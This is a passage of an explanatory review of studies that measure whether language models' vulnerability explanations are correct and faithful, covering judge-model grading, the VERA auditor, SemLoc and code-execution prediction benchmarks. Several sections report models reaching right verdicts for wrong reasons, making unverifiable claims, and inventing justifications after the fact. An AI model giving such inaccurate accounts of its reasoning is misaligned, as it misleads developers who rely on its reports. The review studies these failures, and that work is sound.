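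The best model handled both versions correctly, explanation included, in fewer than 30% of pairs. That is a share of all pairs, including those where the model missed the vulnerability, so it doesn't support Lu and colleagues' inference that a model that has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether explanations stayed correct when the code looked different, using 100 small synthetic programs from the Juliet test suite, a public collection of deliberately faulty code. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that didn't affect how the programs behaved. Two of the researchers checked every altered program. Average reasoning F1 fell from 53.5% to 26.8% under the basic prompt and from 62.0% to 47.5% under the guided prompt.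 Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23% without the hint about the type of vulnerability, but only from 96% to 80% with it.

Juliet has been public for years, so the models may have seen the original programs in training. Part of the drop could come from losing that advantage.

### Misread code and ignored evidence

Lu and colleagues read 400 of the answers and sorted the flawed explanations into 12 failure modes. GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 mismatches the same way. Its agreement with the human sorting was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

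Two groups of errors dominated in every model. In the first, the model misreads the code by losing track of a value, misjudging which branch will run, or misunderstanding what a line or another function does. In the second, the model reasons badly from what it has read. It may ignore evidence against its conclusion, such as an existing check, assume something false about the environment, or mistake a feature that often accompanies a vulnerability for its cause, which seems to be what happens when it blames `sprintf`.

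Invented details, such as a variable that doesn't exist, were less common. This makes wrong explanations harder for reviewers to catch, because a made-up variable is easy to spot, while an explanation that overlooks one check can still quote every line accurately.

Agents A and B from the order program fit this scheme. A assumed that two refund requests must arrive simultaneously, which is a false premise about the environment. B misread another function and believed that `ship()` refuses refunded orders. Lu and colleagues found that errors often occur together. A misread branch, for example, may supply the false premise for a later conclusion. But three quarters of the mismatches came with wrong verdicts, so these counts describe bad explanations in general more than those that come with correct verdicts.

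The proposed remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph. The graph starts from facts copied from the code, and every later step must name the earlier steps it relies on. Training rewards the model for connecting everything to a conclusion and for getting the conclusion right. On a separate set of 114 code samples, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a reasoning F1 of 78.9% under the guided prompt, compared with 76.1% for the best setup of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the basic prompt, Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.6% and the better of the two DAGVUL models scored 71.0%. That DAGVUL model had become cautious, with a reasoning precision of 92%, but it found and correctly explained only 58% of the vulnerabilities.

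### How much of this is luck?

Half of the 228 samples were faulty, so random guessing would have got about 2,280 of the 4,560 verdicts right. The models got 2,394 right, or 52.5%. Their best F1 was also lower than the 66.7% that a detector gets by flagging every sample. A model that guesses will sometimes be right without knowing why, so lucky guesses account for part of the 30.3%.

Guessing alone should have produced more correct verdicts with wrong explanations. The models gave 2,166 wrong verdicts. If those were failed guesses, about as many guesses should have succeeded, which is three times the 725 correct verdicts with a mismatched cause. In that case, the judge must have accepted the explanations for many of the lucky verdicts.

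This can happen in two ways. A model can name the right cause for a faulty function because that cause is common in such code, then name it again for the repaired version. And a model that calls a repaired function safe has no vulnerability to explain. Lu and colleagues include these "safe" verdicts in the 2,394, although they count them as successes in their reasoning scores regardless of the explanation. The share of wrong explanations is probably higher than 30.3% among warnings alone.

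The ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them is GPT-3.5. Newer models still have the problem. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Of the correct warnings, between 26% and 55% were what they call lucky hits, with the right label and the wrong reason. When an explanation was wrong, it was often "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual bug.

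Sun and Meng also compared models that saw only the function with models that could request searches of the rest of the project. With these searches, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 faulty functions, up from 39, but it explained only 36 correctly, up from 23.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 64 pairs of functions. The faulty version in each pair uses memory after the program has freed it. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time but named the correct type of vulnerability for only 3% to 16% of the faulty functions.

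According to the abstract of that paper, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results don't show this. The nearest figure is that 61% of Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge, such as published vulnerability reports, were wrong. Sonnet 5 made such appeals in 44% of its answers, and the other three models almost never did. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers contained claims that nobody could verify from the code shown.

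Agents may do better. In an exploratory run by Lu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex, which could fetch more code from the project, reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%.

### Can a judge model grade explanations?

GPT-5 did the grading, so its mistakes affect the headline figure. Lu and colleagues checked 200 answers that GPT-5 had labelled "mismatch" and 200 it had labelled "match". They disagreed with 9% of the "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of the "match" labels.

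If these rates also hold among the 2,394 correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches were really matches, and about 25 of the 1,669 matches were really mismatches. The corrected number of wrong explanations would be 725 − 65 + 25 = 685, or 28.6% of the correct verdicts.

The rates may not hold for correct verdicts, though. Most mismatch labels belong to wrong verdicts, where the mismatch is usually obvious, so GPT-5's mistakes may be concentrated among the correct verdicts. In the extreme case, where all of its false mismatches (9% of 2,846, or about 256) are in this group, about 21% of correct verdicts would still have wrong explanations.

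GPT-5 also drafted the reference causes, using the code changes, the vulnerability descriptions and the developers' discussions. It marked 94 cases in the wider collection as unresolved. Human reviewers settled 14 of these and discarded the rest. For another 100 cases, chosen at random from those GPT-5 classed as resolved, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing the draft, and their conclusions matched it every time. The test consists of these 100 cases and the 14 settled by reviewers. GPT-5 was not among the tested models, so it never graded its own answers.

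A judge with a reference does fairly well elsewhere too. Sun and Meng gave GPT-4.1 the official description of each vulnerability and the code change that fixed it. On 50 cases, its grades agreed with one security researcher's 96% of the time and with another's 94% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

Judging explanations is much harder without a reference. Hu and colleagues had three older models (GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3) look for errors in free-form explanations with only the code to compare them against. The judges found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where mechanical checks of a structured version of the reasoning found an error. In one case, the reasoning set a pointer to null, meaning that it points to nothing, and used it in the next step, but concluded that the code had no null-pointer errors. The judge called this analysis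 correct. Giving the judges a list of errors to look for changed their conclusions about the same explanations in 57% to 76% of cases.

The two kinds of judge also have different jobs. One compares a stated cause with a known one, which is like marking an exam with the answer key. The other has to find a false step in a plausible argument about unfamiliar code, which requires much of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

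### Why one study found almost no wrong explanations

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (April 2026) reported a far more favourable result in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They asked four inexpensive models about vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python. A practitioner scored a sample of the explanations from 0 to 2 each for correctness and completeness. Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks on both for 235 of 251 functions (93.6%). Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest share of full marks, at 82%, mostly because it left out how an attacker could exploit the bug or how to repair it.

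The task explains the gap better than the source of the code does, since Lu and colleagues took some of their vulnerabilities from ReposVul, the same collection that Lira and colleagues used. Every function Lira and colleagues tested was vulnerable, so a model that always reported a bug would always have given the correct verdict. Their test included no repaired versions to show whether a model would give the same explanation after the bug was fixed.

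The amount of code in the prompt may also matter. The scored explanations came from prompts that contained only the vulnerable function, so the models had fewer places to look for a cause. When Lira and colleagues added the functions that the vulnerable one calls, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 54% of vulnerabilities, down from 74%.

The correctness scores also seem inconsistent with the detection rate. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 76% of the functions when it saw them alone, but 91% of its sampled explanations got full marks for correctness, even though an explanation of why a function is safe cannot identify the vulnerability in it. Either the sample favoured functions that the model had flagged or the scoring was generous. One person did all the scoring, so there is no second set of scores to compare.

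Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), in *QuiLL*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 15 vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. The best model, GPT-4, got both the verdict and the reason right in 32.8% of its answers. That percentage includes answers with wrong verdicts, so to compare it with the 30.3%, we need the share among correct verdicts. When Gemini could consult similar examples, 19.2% of its answers had the right verdict and the right reason, and 31.3% had the right verdict but the wrong reason, so 62% of its correct verdicts had a wrong reason. The same calculation gives 57% for Phi-4 and 43% for Llama 3.

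Safdar and colleagues graded each reason by converting it and its reference into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. This rewards explanations that are on the right topic. It would probably give similar scores to "`refund()` tests `paid_at` when it should test `state`" and to the same sentence with the two fields swapped, although only one describes our bug.

| Study | Answers counted | Grader | Wrong explanations |
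|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | correct verdicts, faulty and repaired code | GPT-5 with a reference cause | 30% |
| Sun and Meng | correct verdicts, faulty code only | GPT-4.1 with the description and the fix | 26–55% |
| Safdar and colleagues | correct verdicts, faulty and repaired code (three models) | similarity to a reference text | 43–62% |
| Lira and colleagues | sampled explanations, faulty code only | one practitioner | 3–9%, including incomplete ones |

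The same answers can get different results under different grading rules. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four common rules. Depending on the rule, a report counts as correct if it says that a vulnerability exists, points to the right place, names the right category, or follows the reference reasoning.

In the double refund example, all three agents pass under the existence rule. They also pass under the location rule, since they all point to `refund()`. Under the category rule, A would fail because it reports a timing problem, but B would pass because the missing check it reports belongs to much the same category as the real defect.

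Sun and colleagues give a real example in which even a correct category is misleading. A function in an email program requests a block of memory, can get a null pointer back if the size is zero, and then uses that pointer. Another pointer in the same function can also be null, for an unrelated reason. A model that reports only this other pointer names the right function and category but misses the bug in question. The reasoning rule would catch this mistake, but it would also reject a model that traced the right bug backwards from the crash, because the reference traces it forwards.

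Sun and colleagues instead describe each bug by its essential statements and three conditions: where the bad value arises, how it spreads, and where it causes harm. A report can cover these in any order. They say that matching reports this way made grading about 30% more accurate. For the order program, the chain would start with `pay()` setting `paid_at`, continue with `refund()` leaving it in place, and end with `refund()` or `ship()` treating it as proof that the order is still active. B's account contains only part of that chain.

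### Tracing a known bug through a whole project

In most of these tests, the model is given the right function. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an entire project and the published advisory about a vulnerability in it, so they knew that the bug existed and roughly what it was. They had to find where an attacker can enter the program, where the harm occurs, and which steps connect the two. The benchmark has 184 advisories and 408 such paths in 23 projects, and human reviewers checked the paths against the code.

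Ji and colleagues grade locations instead of prose, so fluent writing does not raise the score. A location counts as correct if it is in the right file and within five lines of the reference.

The test on the 31 advisories with the longest paths covered three models, each in three harnesses. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenHands harness, found both ends of at least one path for seven advisories (22.6%). The same model in the Claude Code harness did so for three (9.7%). The test did not include the strongest closed models, and the agents could read the code but not run it.

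The agents also struggled when they were told both ends of a path and only had to fill in the steps between them. The answers closest to the reference path scored 36% for similarity, where 100% means the same locations in the same order. Agents named at most 54% of the reference steps, and at most 27% of the steps they named were in the reference.

These scores don't measure how often explanations are wrong, because an agent that describes a path in more detail than the reference loses points for every extra step, even if all the steps are correct. The results for finding where an attack begins and where it does damage are better evidence, because there is less room for disagreement about those two points. Agents that already had a description of the bug usually couldn't connect it to the code.

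### Does the explanation show how the model reached its verdict?

An explanation can misdescribe the program or how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, whether or not it is correct about the program. Agent A's explanation is wrong, but it would be faithful if A flagged the program because of its theory about simultaneous requests. Another agent could flag the program because refund code looks suspicious and then give C's explanation from memory. That explanation would be correct but unfaithful.

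A written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because each word a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it. In their basic prompt, Safdar and colleagues asked for the verdict first and then for a reason in under 50 words. That reason cannot have produced the verdict, though a reasoning model may have worked something out before it began its answer. Lira and colleagues asked for the explanation first, so it could have influenced the verdict but didn't necessarily do so.

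A preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool* (2026) provides direct evidence that written reasoning can affect answers. The model deepseek-chat correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 88% to 89% of the time when it answered immediately and 98% to 100% of the time when it reasoned step by step. The researchers also checked 1,257 factual claims in the reasoning and found very few errors, but several were in reasoning that ended in the right answer. In these cases, the model either corrected the error without writing the correction down or never relied on the false step. Safdar and colleagues cite similar findings by Shen and colleagues, who concluded that a model's explanation can be a rationalisation after the fact.

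For vulnerabilities, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning errors were about equally common behind right and wrong verdicts, and that models often made the same errors on the faulty and repaired versions of a function. They conclude that models react to suspicious-looking code and then invent a chain of events to justify the verdict.

The repeated errors support this, but the equal error rates are weaker evidence than they seem. If verdicts are not much better than chance, as in the first experiment, sorting explanations by whether the verdict is correct is close to sorting them at random. Both groups will then have about the same error rate whether or not the explanations are faithful.

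A model can also describe code correctly but reach the wrong verdict. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to describe what functions do, such as how they use memory, without judging whether they are safe. Two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of the descriptions they checked as fully correct. One function reads from a list without checking that the position is within the list's length. GPT-5.4 noted the missing check in its description, but called the function safe when it was given only the code and asked for a verdict.

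Trad and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on both the code and the descriptions. Its F1 was 7.3 points higher than that of a classifier trained on the code alone, so the descriptions contained useful information about vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 did not use that information in its own verdict on the example.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an evaluator has to change the stated cause and see whether the verdict changes too. Comparing the explanation with the code cannot show this. The evaluator could tell Agent A, in one added line of the prompt, that the server handles requests for the same order one at a time. If A withdraws its report, its verdict did depend on its theory, and both were wrong. If A still reports a double refund but gives a new reason, its verdict did not depend on the theory about simultaneous requests.

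## Can an explanation be checked against the code, state by state?

To check an agent's explanation of a bug, a reviewer has to work out what the explanation implies about each line and compare that with the code. A computer can do much of this work if the agent writes its explanation as a list of claims in a fixed format, such as "`refund()` changes the order from PAID to REFUNDED". Hu and colleagues built VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), which does this for bugs in C and C++ programs.

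### Bugs as forbidden sequences of states

Many bugs consist of doing something in the wrong state. In the double refund, for example, the shop calls `refund()` on an order that is already REFUNDED. VERA mostly deals with memory. A C program requests a block of memory when it needs one and has to free it when finished. It reaches the block through a pointer, a variable that holds the block's address. Two pointers to the same block are aliases.

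In VERA's state machine, a block starts as NULL, becomes ALLOC when the program requests it and becomes FREED when the program frees it. Aliases always share the state of their block. Three bugs then have short definitions:

- A *use-after-free* is any access to a block in the FREED state.
- A *double free* is an attempt to free a block that is already FREED.
- A *memory leak* occurs when a block is still ALLOC but no usable pointer holds its address, so the program can no longer free it.

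A use-after-free is dangerous because the program may have reused the memory after freeing it. According to MITRE's *Use After Free*, the reused memory "belongs" to the code that works with the new pointer, so an access through the old pointer can read or overwrite unrelated data.

Files, database connections and login sessions must also go through their states in the right order, so the method could extend to them. For each, an evaluator would have to define the states, the operations that change them and the forbidden combinations.

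### The right bug in the wrong place

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a short function, `evict_entry`, which removes an entry `e` from a cache. It looks up `e`, calls `cache_remove`, and lowers the count of program parts still using `e`. If the count reaches zero, it frees the entry's name and then the entry itself. It then writes the freed name to a log, which is a use-after-free.

`cache_remove` only deletes a key from an index, but an outdated comment beside the call says that it removes the entry. A model's analysis of the function relied on the comment. The table compares what happens to `e` with what the model wrote.

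| Operation | What happens to `e` | What the model recorded |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` | ALLOC | ALLOC |
| `cache_remove` | stays ALLOC | becomes FREED |
| read the count | allowed | use-after-free |
| free the entry | becomes FREED | nothing |
| write the name to the log | use-after-free | nothing |

The model reported a use-after-free in `evict_entry`, which was the right verdict, function and type of bug. A developer who followed its explanation might lower the count before calling `cache_remove`, but the program would still log a name from freed memory. The judge model given the explanation in ordinary prose also treated the comment as true and accepted the explanation.

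In VERA, the same analysis takes the form of a structured record with four blocks. The *scope* block lists the relevant pointers, their aliases and starting states, and the operations on them. In this example, it omits the two calls that free memory and the line that writes to the log. The *trace* block lists the state changes along each path through the function, and contains the false claim that `cache_remove` frees `e`. The *property* block covers each type of bug and marks use-after-free as present. The *conclusion* block contains the verdict, "vulnerable".

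VERA finds the missing operations and the false state change by comparing the scope and trace with the code. It finds no contradiction between the trace and the verdict, because the verdict follows from the false trace.

### Eight checks

Hu and colleagues distinguish eight ways a record can go wrong, and VERA has one check for each. The last column of the table gives the share of planted errors that each check caught. The ranges cover five types of bug and, for checks 2 and 7, three judge models.

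| Check | Error in the record | Method | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves out or invents a variable or operation, or gives a wrong starting state | fixed rules | 53–68% |
| 2 | treats an assumption about other code as a fact | language model | 20–100% |
| 3 | refers to a path that the record has not declared | fixed rules | 100% |
| 4 | relies on code that can never run | fixed rules | 44–91% |
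| 5 | skips a step in the trace | fixed rules | 59–71% |
| 6 | gives a wrong state change or a wrong order | fixed rules | 100% |
| 7 | misses an alias, invents one or gives it the wrong state | language model | 17–100% |
| 8 | reaches a verdict that contradicts the analysis | mostly fixed rules | 100% |

For the fixed rules, VERA uses a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts. VERA extracts the variables and memory operations and compares them with the record. Fixed rules can't determine whether a sentence rests on an unstated assumption, so check 2 needs a language model. Check 7 also needs one, because tracking aliases exactly would require the whole program. In check 8, a language model compares the written justification with the trace, and rules do the rest. If VERA can't settle a claim because another function's code is missing, it gives a warning instead of an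 error.

`evict_entry` fails checks 1, 2 and 6. Agent A's theory about simultaneous refund requests would probably fail check 2, because the three functions don't show how the server handles requests.

### Planting errors to test the judge

To measure how well a judge finds errors, an evaluator has to know where the errors are. Software testers solve a similar problem with mutation testing, in which they insert faults into a program and count how many the tests catch. Hu and colleagues applied this method to records, writing 13 operators that each introduce one kind of error, for example by deleting a step, removing an alias or reversing the verdict. They ran the operators on records written by Claude Sonnet 5 and got 2,768 altered records, which needed no labeling because the researchers knew what they had changed.

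For comparison, language models searched the same records for the same eight errors without fixed rules. GPT-4.1 caught between none and half of the errors in state changes, depending on the type of bug, while VERA's rules caught all of them. Models seem to have trouble noticing a missing step when the remaining steps read smoothly.

Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the purely LLM-based judge on every check that uses mainly fixed rules. Their detailed results don't support this for checks 1 and 5. On these checks, Mistral Large caught 94% to 100% of the errors and raised false alarms in at most 2% of cases, while VERA caught 53% to 71% of the errors. They attribute Mistral's high scores to flagging too much, which fits checks 3, 4 and 8, where its false-alarm rate was 9% to 26%, but not checks 1 and 5. They also say that VERA caught 91.5% of the errors for check 5, but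 their table gives 59% to 71%.

VERA's false-alarm rate was at most 5% for the rule-based checks, but the test was unlikely to produce a high rate. When planting errors, the researchers preferred records in which VERA had found none, and they ignored any errors that were already there. A fixed rule that passes a record will pass it again after a change that doesn't concern the rule. We therefore don't know how often VERA wrongly flags an ordinary record, and the paper reports no human check of such flags.

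Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Three judge models searched 3,000 unaltered records without being told about the eight categories, and all but 21 of the 41,365 errors they reported fitted one of those categories. But about nine in ten of the errors concerning paths were vaguely worded conditions. The rule for check 3, as Hu and colleagues describe it, checks only for references to undeclared paths, so its perfect score is little evidence that it catches the path errors models usually make.

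*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) compares planted errors with human judgment in another field. Its judges look for mistakes in class diagrams, which show the kinds of things a program deals with and how they are related. People who labelled the judges' criticisms as valid or invalid initially agreed on only 65% of them, so an alternative to human labels is attractive. Tests with 547 planted mistakes ranked the judges in the same order as the human labels did in 11 of 15 comparisons.

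The planted mistakes made judges that criticise a lot look more accurate than they were. GPT-5 mini found 87% of the planted mistakes, but only 36% of its criticisms of the original diagrams were valid. A judge that lists enough problems will sometimes name the planted one by chance, so an evaluator still needs people to check for false alarms.

### What the checks found in real explanations

Before building VERA, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read the prose explanations from their test on 64 pairs of functions. The table gives each model's results in percent. The column for the right type covers only the faulty functions.

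| Model | Right verdict | Right type of bug | Both versions flagged | Cites outside knowledge | Makes unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 16 | 44 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 13 | 33 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 13 | 42 | 44 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 | 46 | 3 | 58 | 0 | 22 |

According to the paper's text, models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but no model in the table exceeds 58%. The table doesn't support the abstract's figure of about 60% for fabricated or unverifiable claims either. Sonnet 5's wrong appeals to outside knowledge (61% of 44%, or 27% of answers) and its unverifiable claims (34%) together cover about 61% of answers, but only if no answer contained both. The same sum is below 30% for the other three models, so the 60% figure describes at most one model.

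Hu and colleagues then used VERA on structured records from six models, including Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4. The functions came from 851 pairs and covered null-pointer errors and unreleased resources as well as the three memory bugs defined above. Five models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, Nemotron 3 Nano, did so 75% of the time.

Wrong state changes occurred in 39% of records and missing steps in 31%, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Scope errors occurred in 51% of records with right verdicts and 48% of those with wrong ones. The analysis contradicted the verdict in 64% and 59%, respectively.

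Most records contradict themselves, which is odd. The models may decide on a verdict first and fill in the form afterwards, as Hu and colleagues suggest. They may also just be careless with a long form, in which case an error in the record would not show that the verdict came from bad reasoning.

Errors repeated on both versions of a function are more informative when compared with chance. If errors on the two versions were independent, both would fail the check for state changes in about 15% of pairs, but both failed in 28%. For contradictory verdicts, the expected rate was 38% and the actual rate was 57%.

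VERA's agreement figures with the LLM-based judges also imply that it found an error in more than nine out of ten of the records compared. Hu and colleagues stress that it found errors in 98% of the cases where all six models wrongly flagged a safe function, but this is only slightly above its usual rate. They suggest that security analysts could use VERA to filter out bad reports, but an analyst who discarded every report in which it found an error would have few left.

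Judge models reading prose explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA flagged, but this figure assumes that VERA was always right. The judges also read different text from VERA, so a step missing from the record may have been present in the prose. The agreement figures suggest a lower number. If every disagreement was an error that only VERA flagged, the judges missed between 59% and 78% of the flagged records, depending on the judge model.

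### Running the explanation

Unlike VERA, which never runs the program, *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's claims into checks that run inside it. The system, SemLoc, starts with a faulty function and a set of tests, some of which fail. A language model states properties that should hold at particular points in the code. SemLoc inserts these as runtime checks, then runs the tests to find which properties the program violates.

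Their example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by replacing each number x with e^x divided by the sum of e^x over the whole list. Because e^x is too large for the computer to represent when x is large, programmers first subtract the largest number, m, from every number. The faulty version adds m instead. For small numbers this makes no difference, because the extra factor e^m is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For an input like 1000 and 1001, the calculation overflows and the result is not a number.

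Two tests with small numbers pass and two with large numbers fail, although all four execute the same lines. The model stated four properties:

| Property | Passing tests | Failing tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list is not empty | hold | hold | 0 |
| m is the largest number in the list | hold | hold | 0 |
| After the shift, no number is above zero | violate | violate | 0.71 |
| Every result lies between 0 and 1 | hold | violate | 1 |

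The score measures how closely violations of a property coincide with test failures. It equals f / √(F × (f + p)), where F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that violate the property. The property about the results gets the highest score because every failing test violates it and no passing test does, but it describes a symptom. The property about the shifted numbers describes the cause and scores lower because the wrong values also occur in the passing tests, where they happen to cancel out.

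SemLoc separates the two by having a language model rewrite one line so that a property holds, then running the tests again. Changing the line that returns the results doesn't fix the failing tests, but changing the line that adds m makes all four pass. This applies Zeller's test for a cause to a hypothesis supplied by a language model.

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 809 real bugs in Python programs. When asked only for the faulty lines, the models gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 76.2% of their answers, and 84.1% of these confident answers were right. Only a third of the wrong answers had a confidence below 0.9. SemLoc could confirm 68.4% of its first answers with a change that made all tests pass, and 93.6% of the confirmed answers were right. Only for GPT-5.5 were confident answers right about as often as confirmed ones (95.6% and 94.7%), so asking that model how sure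 it was worked as well as running the tests.

The checks made the answers easier to trust but no more accurate. SemLoc's first answer was right for 81.4% of the bugs, compared with 82.0% for a model that had the same information but ran nothing.

A successful change also doesn't show that the explanation behind it was correct. Among the properties that failing tests violated, 51.9% were false, because the repaired program violated them too. In one program, a line should have rounded `size/2` down to a whole number. The model generated a true property, that the result should equal the rounded value, and a false one, that the result should never equal the unrounded value. The two values are equal whenever `size` is even. More failing tests violated the false property (17) than the true one (9), and the change based on the false property repaired the bug. Across all the bugs, about 90% of successful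 changes came from checks placed at the faulty line, whether the property was true or false.

Unlike a developer looking for a bug, an evaluator usually has the repaired program. The evaluator could therefore test an explanation by requiring its stated property to fail on the faulty version and hold on the repaired one. Of the properties that SemLoc ran, 27.4% met this standard.

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used logic instead of tests. They had a model translate explanations of 20 memory bugs into logical facts, then had a solver check whether the bug followed from those facts. Of the 88 explanations that people had judged valid, the solver confirmed 18 after one attempt at translation and 36 after five. It failed to confirm the rest mostly because the model left out facts that were in the explanation. The solver never confirmed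 an invalid explanation in this experiment, but it did not check whether the facts were true of the code. The false claim about `cache_remove` could therefore pass, since a use-after-free does follow from it.

*Verify the Verifier* (2026) applies a stricter rule to hardware designs. A model looks for bugs in recordings of tests that passed, and each finding has to be turned into a formal statement about the design that a verification program then confirms. The method yielded 41 confirmed bugs in four components of an open-source chip project. Finding suspicious behaviour was easier than stating it formally. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for memory bugs, in which the language model collects and interprets evidence but never decides whether an access is safe.

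### Missing code and the effect of the form

VERA checks only the code that the model is given. To show that a program never releases a resource, one has to follow every path out of the function, including paths that continue into functions that aren't shown. Models in Hu and colleagues' experiment flagged 75% of the functions with this bug and 73% of the safe ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Some records contained release operations that were not in the given code. VERA flags these, but a person has to search the rest of the project to find out whether they exist there.

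The form can also change the reasoning it is supposed to record. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked agents whether two repairs would lead to the same test results. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow a template, stating its premises and tracing each test before answering, its accuracy on 170 difficult pairs rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, and it took 2.8 times as many steps. In one case, an agent without the template assumed that `format` was Python's standard function. The agent with the template looked it up and found that the project had its own function of that name, which made one of the repairs crash.

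Requiring answers in a fixed format can also make them less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that it lowered six open models' accuracy on mathematics, science and logic problems by about 1 to 7 percentage points, but did not lower the accuracy of three recent closed models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) traces such losses to models filling in the format before they have finished reasoning, and finds that accuracy recovers when models can reason freely first.

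Letting a model reason freely and fill in the record afterwards may improve its answers, but an auditor can't assume that the record reflects its reasoning. VERA also has fewer claims to check when the record is sparse, so the model can look more reliable than it is.

A record can match the code and still miss the root cause. Agent B could trace the double refund as pay, refund, refund, with every state change correct. B wrongly believes that `ship()` refuses refunded orders, but the trace doesn't include a call to `ship()`, so the mistake doesn't show up there. To find it, an auditor would have to ask B what `ship()` does to an order in REFUNDED.

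## Can the model predict what the program will do?

Anyone can check a prediction of what `ship()` does to an order in REFUNDED by running the program. No judge model has to compare explanations, and a fluent answer with the wrong value scores nothing. Prediction therefore tests a mental model more directly than explanation does. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) also gives a practical reason to use prediction, since checking the answers is easy to automate. But a wrong mental model can produce right predictions, so the choice of questions matters a lot.

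### Four questions for agent B

Agent B knows that `refund()` doesn't check for an earlier refund, but believes that `ship()` refuses refunded orders. The table shows how B would answer four kinds of question, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kind | Question | Right answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for an input | A new order goes through pay, refund, ship, refund. What is its final label, and how many refunds does the customer get? | REFUNDED, two | REFUNDED, two |
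| Input for an output | Which three calls leave a new order in SHIPPED after a refund? | pay, refund, ship | none |
| Intermediate state | What is the label after the third call in the first question? | SHIPPED | REFUNDED |
| Changed program | If `refund()` accepted only PAID and SHIPPED orders, how many refunds would the same four calls produce? | two | one |

Agent B answers the first question correctly, but for the wrong reason. It predicts that the shop will refuse the third call and then refund an order that is still in REFUNDED, but `ship()` has moved the order to SHIPPED. Agent A, which attributes the bug only to simultaneous requests, would predict a single refund and get even the first question wrong.

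*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on DexBench, a benchmark with 445 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model predicts which lines of a Python program will run for a given input, then changes the input so that the program takes a branch it had skipped. The paper reports that doing well on one task didn't translate into success on both. That is partly to be expected, because a model that gets 80% of each task right will get only 64% of the pairs right if its mistakes on the two tasks are independent.

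### From short functions to long runs

The best-known prediction benchmark, CRUXEval (2024), has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Models predict the output for an input, or find an input that produces a given output. REval, from the same period, added questions about which lines run, what value a variable has after a given line, and which statement comes next. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier models predicted 46% to 81% of CRUXEval's outputs and recent ones predict 93% to 98%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from one another.

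Newer benchmarks use harder code or include questions about the program's state during execution. *CodeSense* (2025) uses code from real projects, and some of its questions are about a variable's value after a given number of loop iterations. *CoRE* (2026) adds an average of 4.1 questions about intermediate values to each problem.

The most useful current scores come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), which covers 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has a short and a long input for the same program. Without running anything, the model has to predict the output for both inputs. It also has to predict the values of several variables at two points in the run on the long input, one inside a loop and one just after it.

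One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds to a running total at each character. It prints 9 for the short input, 00110, and 251,502 for the long input, which is 01 repeated 501 times. Getting the second number doesn't require working through all 1,002 characters, because a pattern appears after the first few. Each 1 adds 2 to the total, and the 0s add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, so the 1s contribute 1,002 and the 0s contribute 250,500. A model that finds this pattern has arguably understood the program better than one that works through every step, but both get the same score.

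The table gives the percentage of right answers for the four models with their reasoning turned up.

| Model | Short input | Long input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
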